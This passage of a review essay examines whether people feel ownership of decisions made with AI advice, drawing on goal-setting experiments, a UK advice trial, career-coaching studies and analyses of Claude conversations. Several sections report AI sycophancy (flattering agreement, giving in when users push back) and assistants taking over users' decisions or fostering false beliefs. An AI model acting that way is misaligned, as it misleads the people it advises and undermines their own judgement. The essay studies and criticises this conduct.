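| Ownership (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 (own higher) |
| Commitment (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 (own higher) |
| Importance (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 (own higher) |
| Confidence in achieving the goal (1 to 7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 (own higher) |
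| Difficulty (1 to 7) | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 (own higher) |
| Clarity (1 to 7) | 6.07 | 6.18 | 0.15 (not significant) |

Four people who independently rated 90 of the goals also found the AI's much better (4.29 compared with 3.06). This is unsurprising because GPT-5.2 was told to write goals with exactly the five qualities that the raters scored. None of the five is about whether the person wanted the goal. "Relevant" comes closest, but a rater can only guess how relevant a goal is to someone else.

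Chi and colleagues predicted that the AI's goals would make people at least as confident, because a clear goal looks easier to reach. People found the AI's goals less difficult but felt less capable of achieving them. Perhaps they doubted they would keep working at something they hadn't chosen.

The averages don't show how much ownership varied among the people who retyped the AI's goals. Their scores had a standard deviation of 1.90, compared with 0.86 among those who wrote their own, so a fair number must have felt the AI's goals were theirs. That is reasonable, since the goals came from what they had written about their own lives.

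### Two weeks later

Of the 470 participants, 332 completed a follow-up survey two weeks later. They had started with about the same ownership and commitment as those who dropped out, and return rates were similar in the study's two groups. People who had retyped the AI's goals remembered them less accurately than the other group remembered theirs, even though the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines, which might have made them easier to recall.

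Participants then saw their three goals again and said whether they had taken at least one concrete action towards each. Of the people who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had acted on two or more, compared with 46.6% of those who had retyped the AI's. On average, the first group had acted on 1.95 goals and the second on 1.43.

Average ownership of the AI's goals hardly changed, from 4.19 at the start to 4.23 among those who returned. In theory, people can come to own something by investing themselves in it, but two weeks were not enough here, perhaps because many people had invested nothing. Commitment to the AI's goals also stayed about the same, while commitment to self-written goals fell by 0.41 points. Chi and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, in which commitment to the AI's goals was already too low to fall much further. But it started at 4.53 on a scale that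 goes down to 1, so it had room to fall. People who wrote their own goals may have had more New Year enthusiasm to lose.

The difference in action is large, but nobody checked what participants reported. Self-written goals were also less specific, which may have made it easier for people to say they had acted on them. Someone whose goal is to "get healthier" can count a single salad as a concrete action, while someone whose goal is to walk for 30 minutes four times a week by the end of March may feel that one short walk doesn't count.

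People who wrote their own goals could also choose something they had already started, such as a course that began in January. The AI had only the reflection to work from. If this happened often, people acted more on their own goals because those goals fitted their plans, not because they had written the sentences themselves.

### How much of the difference was due to ownership?

Chi and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate factor, in this case ownership. They multiplied how much lower ownership was among people who retyped the AI's goals by how much more likely people were to act if they felt more ownership than others in the same group.

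Ownership accounted for 84% to 108% of the differences in commitment, importance and confidence. A share above 100% means the AI's goals would have scored slightly better than self-written ones if ownership had been equal. The quality of the goals accounted for none of these differences. However, the ratings overlap, and people gave them in one sitting. Someone who feels a strong personal connection to a goal is unlikely to deny that it reflects what they want.

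Action is a better test because it is a different kind of outcome and came later. Ownership accounted for 32% of the effect on action, an estimated 0.41 in log-odds (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.81). The interval barely excludes zero, so ownership could have contributed almost nothing, or about twice the estimate. The rest of the effect was hardly more certain (p = 0.047). The experiment is strong evidence that people said they acted less on the AI's goals, but weak evidence about how much of that decrease was due to ownership.

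Even a precise estimate would not show that ownership caused people to act. Chi and colleagues randomised who wrote the goals, but they could not randomise how much ownership each person felt. Suppose the AI told one participant to take up running again, which she had been meaning to do for months, and told another to learn Spanish because he had mentioned a holiday in Seville. She would probably feel more ownership than he would and be more likely to act, but both could happen just because the goal suited her. Chi and colleagues argue that the causal direction is clear because they measured ownership before anyone could act. That rules out action causing the earlier feeling of ownership, but a third factor, such as how well the goal suited the person, could still have caused both.

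### People who doubt themselves

People with low general self-efficacy, which Chi and colleagues measured before the reflection, lost more ownership. They put the loss at about 55% greater for someone one standard deviation below the mean than for someone one standard deviation above it. Their figures imply that the less confident person lost roughly 2.5 points on the seven-point scale and the more confident one lost roughly 1.6, which is still a large loss.

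Chi and colleagues call this a paradox because they expect people who doubt themselves to be most likely to ask an AI for help. But they did not measure who seeks help, and the study of professionals setting budgets found no simple link between self-efficacy and revising a decision after AI input.

Another possible explanation is that confident people agree more readily with any positive statement about themselves. They had little room to score higher than others on ownership of self-written goals, which averaged 6.22 out of 7, but plenty of room on ownership of the AI's goals, which averaged 4.19. The gap between the two would then be smaller among confident people even if the AI's writing affected everyone equally. Researchers could check this by using a scale with more room at the top, or by asking people what share of the work was theirs instead of whether they agree with statements.

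### Replacing the choice or only the words

GPT-5.2 both chose and worded the three goals that people retyped. Chi and colleagues describe their experiment as isolating authorship, because everyone wrote the same kind of reflection. But it does not separate choosing a goal from wording it, and the two could have very different effects on ownership. If Hanna had decided to leave and asked the assistant to write her resignation letter, few people would think she had given the decision away. Many would think so if the assistant had read about her boredom and announced that she was leaving.

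The participants also had less influence than most people who ask an assistant for help. They had not asked for goals, could not reply, and could not change the wording. Chi and colleagues argue that retyping should, if anything, have narrowed the gap in ownership, since both groups had to type. It could also have widened the gap, because copying someone else's sentences while software checks every word may have felt like a punishment. Either way, the experiment tested an AI that replaces the person's part in setting a goal. Advice that a person can question or ignore may have a smaller effect.

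A goal is also easier to abandon than a decision like Hanna's. Someone who feels little ownership of a plan to exercise can just not exercise. Hanna can send her resignation in one evening, before she has found out whether the decision feels like hers, and then she has to live with it. Low ownership might therefore stop people from pursuing their goals without stopping them from making major decisions.

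Researchers could separate the effect of choosing goals from the effect of wording them by asking all participants to name three goals in a few words each. Half would then write their goals out in full, and half would have an AI do it. If feelings of ownership hardly differed between the two groups, most of the loss that Chi and colleagues found would have come from letting the AI choose.

### What writers feel they own

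Research on writing gives some idea of how wording alone affects ownership. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) asked people for stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. Participants wrote either the whole story or a prompt from which GPT-3.5 wrote it. In two experiments, with 31 and 34 people, everyone did four versions of the task and rated their ownership of each story from 1 to 7.

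| What the person wrote | Ownership, first experiment | Ownership, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 | |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| A prompt of 175 to 200 words | | 4.70 |
| A prompt of 200 to 250 words | | 4.54 |
| The whole story, without AI | 6.29 | 6.19 |

A prompt about as long as the story restored roughly 60% of the ownership that people lost with a three-word prompt. Even longer prompts didn't increase ownership further. In the first experiment, people felt more ownership when the finished story was more similar to their prompt. Most of the longer prompts contained plot details, and some read like partly finished stories.

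People whose prompts were as long as the story still felt about 1.6 points less ownership when the AI wrote the final version, which suggests that the wording itself affects ownership. But finding the words is a much larger part of writing a story than of deciding whether to leave a job, so Hanna may lose less ownership if an AI words her decision.

Prompt length probably matters only because people use the extra words to say what they want. The participants in the goal experiment also wrote at least 100 words, but they wrote about the past year and were not asked what they wanted to do next. Hanna could similarly write the assistant a long message about her manager and her boredom without working out anything about the new job.

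A later study, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2025), supports this reading. In it, 29 people wrote prompts in a chat window that made short ones tedious to send. Unless they wrote 150 words, they had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. They wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership than with an ordinary button, though they also found the task more frustrating. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so some of the gain could have come from practice. In a second experiment with 30 people, an AI also suggested ways to expand the prompt. Prompts got longer still, but ownership did not rise further. If an assistant suggests what Hanna should say about herself and she agrees, her message will be longer without containing more of her own thinking.

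Having a small influence over an AI-written text may do little to make people feel it is theirs. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to produce postcards from New York in four ways. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI's draft, chose one of three AI drafts, and received one without any input. People felt that all three kinds of AI postcard belonged more to the AI than the one they had written themselves did. The three kinds did not differ significantly, although 30 people are too few to detect a modest difference. Training the AI on a person's own writing made no detectable difference either.

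Editing made people feel more in control than choosing or receiving a postcard, and those who felt more in control tended to feel more ownership. The link was weak, which fits the negotiation study by Ma and colleagues, where ownership fell while the sense of control stayed level. Choosing among three drafts is perhaps closest to a common kind of advice, in which an assistant lists three options and the user picks one. If the postcard results apply to decisions, picking from the assistant's list would not increase ownership much.

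People may also claim in public what they don't feel they own. For each kind of AI postcard, at most seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author when they put the postcard online. In a second study, 96 people received two postcards, one supposedly by an AI and one by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time they picked authors from a list that included both, but 26% left out the AI and 18% left out Sasha. Hanna might likewise tell her sister "I decided to leave" while feeling that the decision was mostly the assistant's. A questionnaire should therefore ask about the feeling separately from what the person tells others.

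The participants felt slightly more ownership when they believed that an AI rather than Sasha had written the text (d = 0.21). This figure compares two ghostwriters, and nobody in the second study wrote their own postcard, so it doesn't measure the loss of ownership from AI assistance, which is what Chi and colleagues cite it for. Several participants described AI as a tool, like a word processor. That attitude could make it easier to feel ownership of a decision after advice from an AI assistant than after the same advice from a friend.

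### Leading, revising and rejecting

Outside the laboratory, people decide for themselves how much of an AI's output to use. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people in August 2026 about two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that did not. Only 52 people finished the survey. They were recruited largely through the researchers' professional networks, and most used AI many times a day, so the percentages are weak evidence about the general public. Their accounts are more useful as descriptions of what ownership depends on.

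People tended to feel they owned work when they had led it, gone back and forth with the AI, or rewritten its output. Approving the result was not enough. One respondent said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Another had used AI to diagnose two car problems and felt ownership only of the diagnosis where they had steered the search. The two tasks were much the same, so the difference probably came from how they had gone about them.

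A few respondents said that bad output helped them work out what they wanted, because they could see what was wrong with it. The same could easily happen with a decision. If the assistant tells Hanna that she values growth over security and she is annoyed, she has learnt something about what she values. But this only works if she notices that the answer is wrong, and she might miss the error in a fluent answer that is nearly right.

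Needing the AI did not prevent ownership. Respondents said they could definitely have managed without AI on 42% of the tasks they owned and 63% of those they didn't. One person used AI to turn their novels into graphic novels, which they could not have drawn themselves, and compared this to hiring an artist. Many of the disowned tasks were chores, such as routine emails. People also disowned work they could not understand, including code they would have trouble fixing.

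One of the tasks people said they owned was a major life decision. A specialist in clinical informatics used AI to decide which jobs to aim for when changing careers, and said it had found patterns in their experience and choices that they had missed. GPT-5.2 also looked for patterns in people's accounts of their lives, but the goals it suggested felt much less like their own. The difference may be that the specialist had chosen to ask and could presumably argue with the answer. But this is one person's account, and the specialist chose it as an example of something they owned.

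The survey cannot show that leading or revising causes ownership. People may put more work into tasks they already care about. One researcher said they had done the task they felt they owned out of interest and the other out of duty. Respondents also had to explain the difference between their two tasks, and "I was in charge" is a natural explanation whether or not it is true.

### Do explanations help?

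*The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026) concludes that explaining an AI's reasons in detail reduces people's sense of autonomy, even though being able to judge the reasons might be expected to give them more of a part in the decision. In the study, 557 business students received made-up decisions about matters such as hiring and budgets, each with an AI recommendation. Half got a brief statement and half got six to eight reasons. Autonomy, which included feeling that the decision was "MY decision", averaged 3.84 out of 5 with the brief statement and 3.73 with the reasons (d = 0.19).

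The evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. The method section describes ten scenarios, but the results cover six, and the difference was significant in only two of them. At the end, the two groups of students gave almost identical ratings of their autonomy in working with AI (3.37 and 3.38). The students also had no stake in the decisions and rated how they *would* feel. At most, the study is a reason not to assume that five good reasons from an assistant will make Hanna's decision feel more like hers.

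### Help with a major decision

The evidence that people keep ownership is strongest for AI help in which they supply the content. The story experiments provide the most direct evidence, because the researchers controlled how much people wrote. The survey suggests that people can also keep ownership by steering the conversation and by rewriting or rejecting what the AI produces. There is less evidence that they keep it when they pick from a few finished answers or change some words in one.

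Based on their results, Chi and colleagues recommend that an AI start from the user's own draft and suggest revisions, or guide the user through writing a goal. They tested neither approach, but they describe an earlier experiment by Schimpf and others in which chatbots offered guidance, suggestions and feedback while people wrote goals. Although the goals improved, people were no more committed to them. So this kind of help may avoid the loss of ownership without adding motivation.

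None of these experiments involved a major decision. Nobody has compared an assistant that questions people's reasons with one that drafts reasons for them to correct, among people actually deciding whether to leave a job or a partner. The effect of correcting a draft is harder to predict. Hanna might strike out half of the assistant's reasons and feel that the rest are hers, much as an attorney in the survey felt that rewriting the AI's messages made them their own. But because she started from the assistant's list, she might never think of a reason it left out, such as her sister.

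## Do people act on AI advice about their lives, and are they better off weeks later?

Hanna resigned within days of talking to the assistant. To learn how often people act on such advice, researchers have to contact them again after the conversation. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks.

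Participants chose to discuss health, careers or relationships, and answered 16 questions about that topic. The career questions included whether they found their job boring or unsatisfying. They then talked for 20 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Luettgau and colleagues randomly divided the participants into nine groups. Eight groups received personal advice from a chatbot whose hidden instructions varied in whether they included detailed safety rules, a request for concrete actions, and the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control group, talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and reported whether they had followed the advice.

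| Group | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| All eight advice groups | 75.6% |
| Advice groups whose chatbot had personal details | 77.7% |
| Advice groups whose chatbot had no personal details | 73.6% |
| Control group (hobbies and interests) | 59.5% |

The control group received advice too, because the chatbot made suggestions even when the topic was a hobby. Nearly 60% of that group said they followed a suggestion. Nobody checked what participants had done, so some of the 75.6% may just reflect how readily they say yes to this question. The 16-point difference between the groups is therefore more informative than the 75.6%, though hobby advice may be easier or harder to follow than advice about a job.

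Personal details raised the rate by about 4 points (95% interval 0.2 to 8). Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger for assistants that remember hundreds of conversations. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

People who discussed careers were less likely to follow the advice (64.8%) than people who discussed health (73.0%), with relationships in between (70.5%). All three figures are below the overall rate for the advice groups, probably because the two analyses included different sets of participants.

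Luettgau and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the stakes of the main piece of advice in each conversation, based on how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it would be to follow. More than 60% of people followed even the advice rated as having high or very high stakes. The researchers conclude that users do not rely on AI less when more is at stake. However, the estimate pointed towards people following advice less at higher stakes, and its interval only just included zero (−0.17 to 0.01). Most participants also raised fairly low-stakes issues, so the result doesn't show that 60% of people would resign from a job if a chatbot advised it.

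Participants were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. They had probably not considered those suggestions before, just as Julie Neis had not considered Uzès, so some of them may have acted on an option that came from the chatbot. This is only weak evidence about whose decision it was, because a person can think hard about an option that someone else suggested.

### Well-being after the advice

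Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires about mood, anxiety, physical symptoms, and social and working life into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the control group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). This difference is small if the score has a standard deviation of about 1, as such scores usually do. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, and the interval included zero.

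The early difference is not good evidence that the advice harmed anyone, because most people will enjoy talking about gardening for 20 minutes more than talking about a difficult manager.

The later result is harder to interpret because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot. Both kinds of conversation may have helped equally, or neither may have had a lasting effect. The second explanation is more likely, since well-being returned roughly to its starting level. The groups also did not differ in how many people developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold. However, the researchers had added a filter that kept 22 participants from seeing potentially harmful messages, so the trial is weaker evidence about the safety of a chatbot without that filter.

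People who said they had followed the advice gained more in well-being than people who had not. But this was also true in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. Someone who is ready to make changes may both follow advice and start to feel better, whatever the advice is.

Three weeks is also too early to judge how a decision like Hanna's turned out, because she would have answered the follow-up before moving or starting the new job.

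### What a "yes" leaves open

People who follow advice may fully own their decision or not own it at all. Suppose an assistant had advised Ravi, Ines and Paul to leave. All three could truthfully say they had followed the advice, although only Ravi had worked out his own reasons. We learn just as little when someone says they didn't follow the advice, because they may have weighed it and rejected it for good reasons, or meant to follow it and never got round to it.

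The trial's other measures don't help separate these cases. After the conversation, participants rated, among other things, how concrete, safe and personally relevant the advice was, how confident they were in it, and whether they would recommend the chatbot. At the follow-up, they said whether the advice had made them feel better. Neither the paper nor its supplement lists a measure of decisional conflict, decision regret, ownership or self-efficacy. The closest item is a pre-conversation question, for participants who chose relationships as their topic, about whether they had hurt others in ways they might regret.

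This is a pity, because in four of the advice groups, the safety rules required the chatbot to make decisions "collaboratively with the user, not forcing any decisions on them". People in these groups followed the advice about as often as people in the other four, but they might still have felt that their decisions were more their own. An ownership scale could have detected this difference. It could not have shown that collaboration caused it, because the same rules also required the chatbot to stick to the evidence, refer people to experts and check that it had understood them.

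The paper also lists no question about what participants were already inclined to do. If Hanna had decided before the conversation to leave, she could have said that she followed the advice even though it changed nothing.

### A chatbot or 20 minutes of thinking

The UK trial can't show whether people would have done as well by thinking about their problem on their own. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*. They asked 517 employed adults, nearly all in the UK and the United States, to set three career goals for the coming month.

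One group typed in their goals without any help. A second group first spent at least 20 minutes writing answers to questions about their background, the activities that energised them and their priorities. They also considered whether they wanted each goal or only felt they should pursue it. The third group discussed similar subjects for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Two weeks later, participants rated their progress towards their goals from 1 to 7.

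| Support | Number of people analysed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 3.02 |
| Written reflection | 111 | 3.34 |
| AI coach | 107 | 3.45 |

In the study by Schimpf and colleagues, people with the AI coach did better than people with no support (d = 0.33, p = 0.016). People who only wrote gained about three quarters as much, and the AI coach did not do significantly better than writing (d = 0.08, p = 0.540). Much of the benefit may therefore have come from thinking about one's goals in an orderly way, which Hanna could do in writing without an AI.

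The AI coach and written reflection may not work equally well. With about 110 people in each group, the data are also consistent with an advantage for the AI coach of up to about d = 0.35. Written reflection did not significantly outperform no support either (p = 0.076). Schimpf and colleagues analysed only 323 of the 517 people, because the others failed an attention check or did not return. Participants also judged their own progress, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

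People liked the AI coach more than their results would suggest. Right after setting their goals, they were more willing to recommend it than the written exercise (d = 0.52), but two weeks later that difference was no longer significant.

Self-concordance and commitment did not differ significantly between the three groups. But in the goal-writing experiment by Chi and colleagues, commitment was much lower when people retyped goals that an AI had chosen. Leon's users worked out their goals with the coach, which may be why their commitment was not lower.

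Leon's users felt more accountable for their progress than the people who wrote (d = 0.43). Schimpf and colleagues regard this as the clearest thing the AI added. They estimate that the extra accountability raised progress by 0.15 points compared with writing, but they did not randomise how accountable people felt, so something else could explain the link between accountability and progress.

Feeling accountable is also different from taking responsibility for a decision. Someone who finishes a training course because she expects Leon to ask about it could score high on accountability, even if she thinks of the course as Leon's idea and hardly as her own goal.

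Other studies of career coaching lack a comparison with writing. *Putting AI into career coaching* (Ebner, Hofer and colleagues, 2026) split 82 people between a coaching chatbot and a waiting list. The chatbot reduced negative feelings over three weeks, but the people who used it might have felt just as much better after writing for half an hour.

### Conversations over several days

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which written reflection had some advantages over reflection with an AI. On four days, young adults reflected on their careers by either talking to a GPT-4o chatbot or answering nearly identical questions in writing. The researchers ran the trial first with 165 students and then with a national sample, of whom 224 finished.

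In the larger study, the chatbot group ended less committed to their career plans and more doubtful about them. They also scored lower on "identification with commitment", which is how far people have come to feel that a choice is truly theirs. This is the closest outcome to endorsement in these follow-up studies. The differences were small, with standardised coefficients between 0.04 and 0.08. At the one-month follow-up, the chatbot group was exploring a wider range of careers (0.13).

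More doubt, like higher decisional conflict, is not necessarily a worse result. But the programme was meant to help people settle on a path as well as explore, and the chatbot seems to have helped less with settling.

Soh and colleagues suggest that people feel more autonomy and ownership when they write alone than when they answer a chatbot. To look for other explanations, Nepal and colleagues analysed all 17,930 conversation turns. The written version asked for each decision once, but the chatbot asked again when people hesitated. The people it pressed most often to decide reported the most doubt at the end. Praise, which the chatbot gave in half of its turns, was not linked to any outcome.

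Nepal and colleagues think the repeated demands are the most likely explanation, given their data. But hesitant people would have received more demands, and their hesitation could also explain why they ended up doubtful. A better test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that accepts "I don't know yet" or to one that asks again.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot either remembered earlier conversations, knew the person's answers to a survey, or had no personal information. The study measured "decision regret", but used the term to mean regret about having told the AI something personal. Someone with a low score could still regret what she said to her husband on the chatbot's advice.

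The researchers also chose each day's topic. They took their last measurements right after the fifth conversation, so participants had little time to act on what they had heard. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personalisation did.

Repeated use may also affect well-being. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who discussed emotional issues with an AI for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). A single conversation had no such effect. The UK trial included only one conversation per person, so it could have missed an effect that appears with repeated use.

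Searches found no study from 2026 that followed people from getting AI advice on a major decision of their own to seeing how it turned out. The career studies come closest, but they measured progress on goals over a month and attitudes to career plans. They did not require participants to be facing a choice like Hanna's.

### Returning a purchase

All these studies rely on what people report, but shops also have a record of customers undoing their choices by returning what they bought. Hou, Yang and colleagues studied how a sense of autonomy affects shoppers who receive AI recommendations in *Enhancing Consumer Decision-Making with AI* (*MIS Quarterly*, 2025). Shoppers who felt that the AI was assisting them rather than choosing for them were more likely to buy and less likely to return what they had bought. The paper reports five laboratory experiments and one field experiment on buying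 clothes, although Syracuse University's *Sense of Autonomy Enhances Consumer Decision Making with AI* (2025) mentions two field experiments.

The increase in purchases complicates the result about returns. Only people who buy something can return it, so if a sense of autonomy leads more people to buy, the buyers in the two groups may differ. One might expect the extra buyers to be less certain and return more, which would make the drop in returns more impressive. But they could also be people who dislike being told what to wear and know exactly what they want, and so return less.

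Paul Pavlou, one of the researchers, says in the University of Miami's *AI meets its human match* (2025) that empowering consumers instead of the AI leads to better decisions. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the research is about a *sense* of autonomy, and shoppers may feel more in control without choosing any more for themselves.

Product returns are a useful measure because they happen after the person has seen the product at home, they take some effort, and the shop records them regardless of what the customer remembers. A return is also a sign that the choice did not last, which neither the UK trial nor the career-coaching study measured.

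Whether a shopper returns a purchase is weak evidence of who chose it. A shopper who picked a coat herself will return it if the sleeves are too short, and one who let the AI choose may keep a coat because it fits. Someone who missed the return deadline may keep a coat she dislikes.

These problems are much worse for life choices, which are harder to undo. Once the council has filled Hanna's old job, she may stay at the software firm even if she would go back given the chance. Or she may leave after eight months because her sister falls ill, and still think moving was right and the decision was hers. Whether she stays depends heavily on her other options and on what happens to her.

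The results on returns are a reason to test whether people stick with life choices longer when an assistant helps without taking over, but they don't show that people do. In Hanna's case, the nearest equivalent to a return would be trying to withdraw her resignation in the six weeks before she moved, when the council might still have taken her back.

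## Can a user be satisfied, and feel in charge, after giving the decision away?

If Hanna had pressed a thumbs-up button after the assistant recommended the new job, the developer would have learnt that she liked the advice, but not whether she had made the decision herself. People can be pleased with a conversation in which they did little of the deciding. They can also feel in charge because they asked all the questions, and still be mistaken about where their conclusion came from.

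### What users think of advice that takes over

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions do not fit those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves her in any of these directions. Anthropic's summary gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give her false ideas about which other roles would suit her, or lead her to put titles and pay above the creative fulfilment she really cares about. Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out her actual motives, and she might send it unchanged.

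Disempowerment in this sense differs from a lack of decision ownership. Paul, who told the assistant to pick, did not make the decision himself, but he would not be disempowered if he understood the new job and it fitted his values. Someone who spent three weeks comparing two jobs and did all the deciding herself would still be slightly disempowered if she relied on an outdated salary figure.

Transcripts rarely show a person's values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation is rated "moderate" for actions if the person hands over some significant decisions or keeps asking what they should do, and "severe" if they hand over many decisions in different parts of their life.

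| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a decision like Hanna's would probably count as mild or moderate, since she handed over a single choice in one evening. Rates also vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

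Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the sample as a whole. This was true for beliefs, values and actions, and the pattern was similar across topics. Users therefore do not seem to mind when an assistant takes over, at least while they are still talking to it. But each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated an assistant that left more of the deciding to them.

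According to Anthropic's summary, the pattern reversed when users appeared to have acted on the advice. Ratings were below average where the conversation contained signs that someone's actions or value judgements had been distorted. Sharma and colleagues point out that these signs often included the user's own expressions of regret. The lower ratings therefore partly reflect how the researchers identified these cases, and may not show that people like handing over a decision only until they have to live with it. If Hanna had returned to the chat to complain, her conversation could have counted as a realised distortion and would probably have got a thumbs-down, but if she had followed the same advice and been happy, the researchers would have had no sign to find.

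In the main sample, about 1 in 5,600 conversations showed signs of a realised distortion of action. One group of roughly 50 cases involved people who had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These people had chosen to ask for a message, read it and pressed send, so they had been in control in the most obvious sense. They still disowned the message, much as people in the goal-writing experiment felt little ownership of goals they had typed themselves.

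People who came to hold false beliefs reacted differently. Sharma and colleagues found signs of such beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. In some, users had adopted conspiracy theories and then ended relationships or confronted people. Most of these users still expressed belief rather than regret, and in the rated sample, such conversations were rated above average. Satisfaction is least useful as a warning in these cases, because a person who noticed the problem would no longer hold the belief.

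The study has other limits. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation on its own, so they would have missed anyone who regretted the advice but never returned to that chat to say so. Claude models rated the conversations, and although more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, that is a generous standard on a four-level scale. The summaries of groups of conversations were not always faithful to the transcripts. People also chose whether to leave a rating, and probably did so more often when a conversation was especially good or bad. Finally, Anthropic makes Claude and controls the data. In a post about giving outsiders access, it acknowledges that AI companies often publish analyses that answer their own questions. As a first step, it has let three outside institutions design studies of Claude's usage data.

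### Advice that agrees with the user

An assistant can also please people by telling them what they want to hear. AI researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". In a study of personal guidance, Anthropic found it in 9% of the roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. One of Anthropic's examples is agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

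Claude was also sycophantic twice as often when people pushed back (18%) as when they did not (9%). In the survey by Wei and colleagues, people tended to feel that work was theirs when they had gone back and forth with the AI. But arguing with an assistant that gives in is a poor way to test one's reasons. If the assistant had warned Hanna about the one-year contract and dropped the warning when she objected, she might have felt that she had thought the matter through, even though she had not learnt whether her objection was sound.

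Anthropic has since trained newer models on the kinds of conversations where this happened. On a deliberately difficult test with relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. But the transcripts could not show what people did as a result of sycophantic advice.

Experiments offer better evidence of its effects. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. Forum users had judged the person asking to be at fault, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the person had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds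 with a chatbot set up to be sycophantic or not. According to the 2025 preprint, which covers two of the experiments, the researchers steered people towards conflicts that were ambiguous, so that beliefs could change, and fairly low-stakes, to limit distress and sensitive disclosures.

The table shows how much higher or lower people rated each item, on a scale of 1 to 7, after the approving advice than after the disapproving advice.

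| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source also varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

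People thought the sycophantic advice was better, so a researcher who compared the two chatbots on user satisfaction would have picked the sycophantic one. But that advice also left people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Cheng and colleagues found that when participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had not.

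Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval, so it is less clear which chatbot changed people's minds more. Suppose someone arrives convinced that she was right to miss a friend's wedding. The approving chatbot may leave her view unchanged, while the disapproving one talks her out of it. She would then be more willing to apologise after the disapproving advice, but that chatbot would have influenced her more. The experiments are good evidence that agreement and disagreement lead to different judgements, but they can't show that people owned their judgements less after agreement.

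There are still reasons to think sycophancy harms ownership. The approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so people had less to reflect on. Participants also frequently described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who asks for an outside opinion on leaving her job and gets her own view back may treat it as independent confirmation, and so count her own view twice.

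Distrusting the adviser did not protect people from its influence either. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People who were told it was an AI trusted it less and rated its advice lower, but the advice affected their judgements just as much. A user who says she is sceptical of the assistant's advice may be sincere and still be influenced by it.

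### Reasons for choices people did not make

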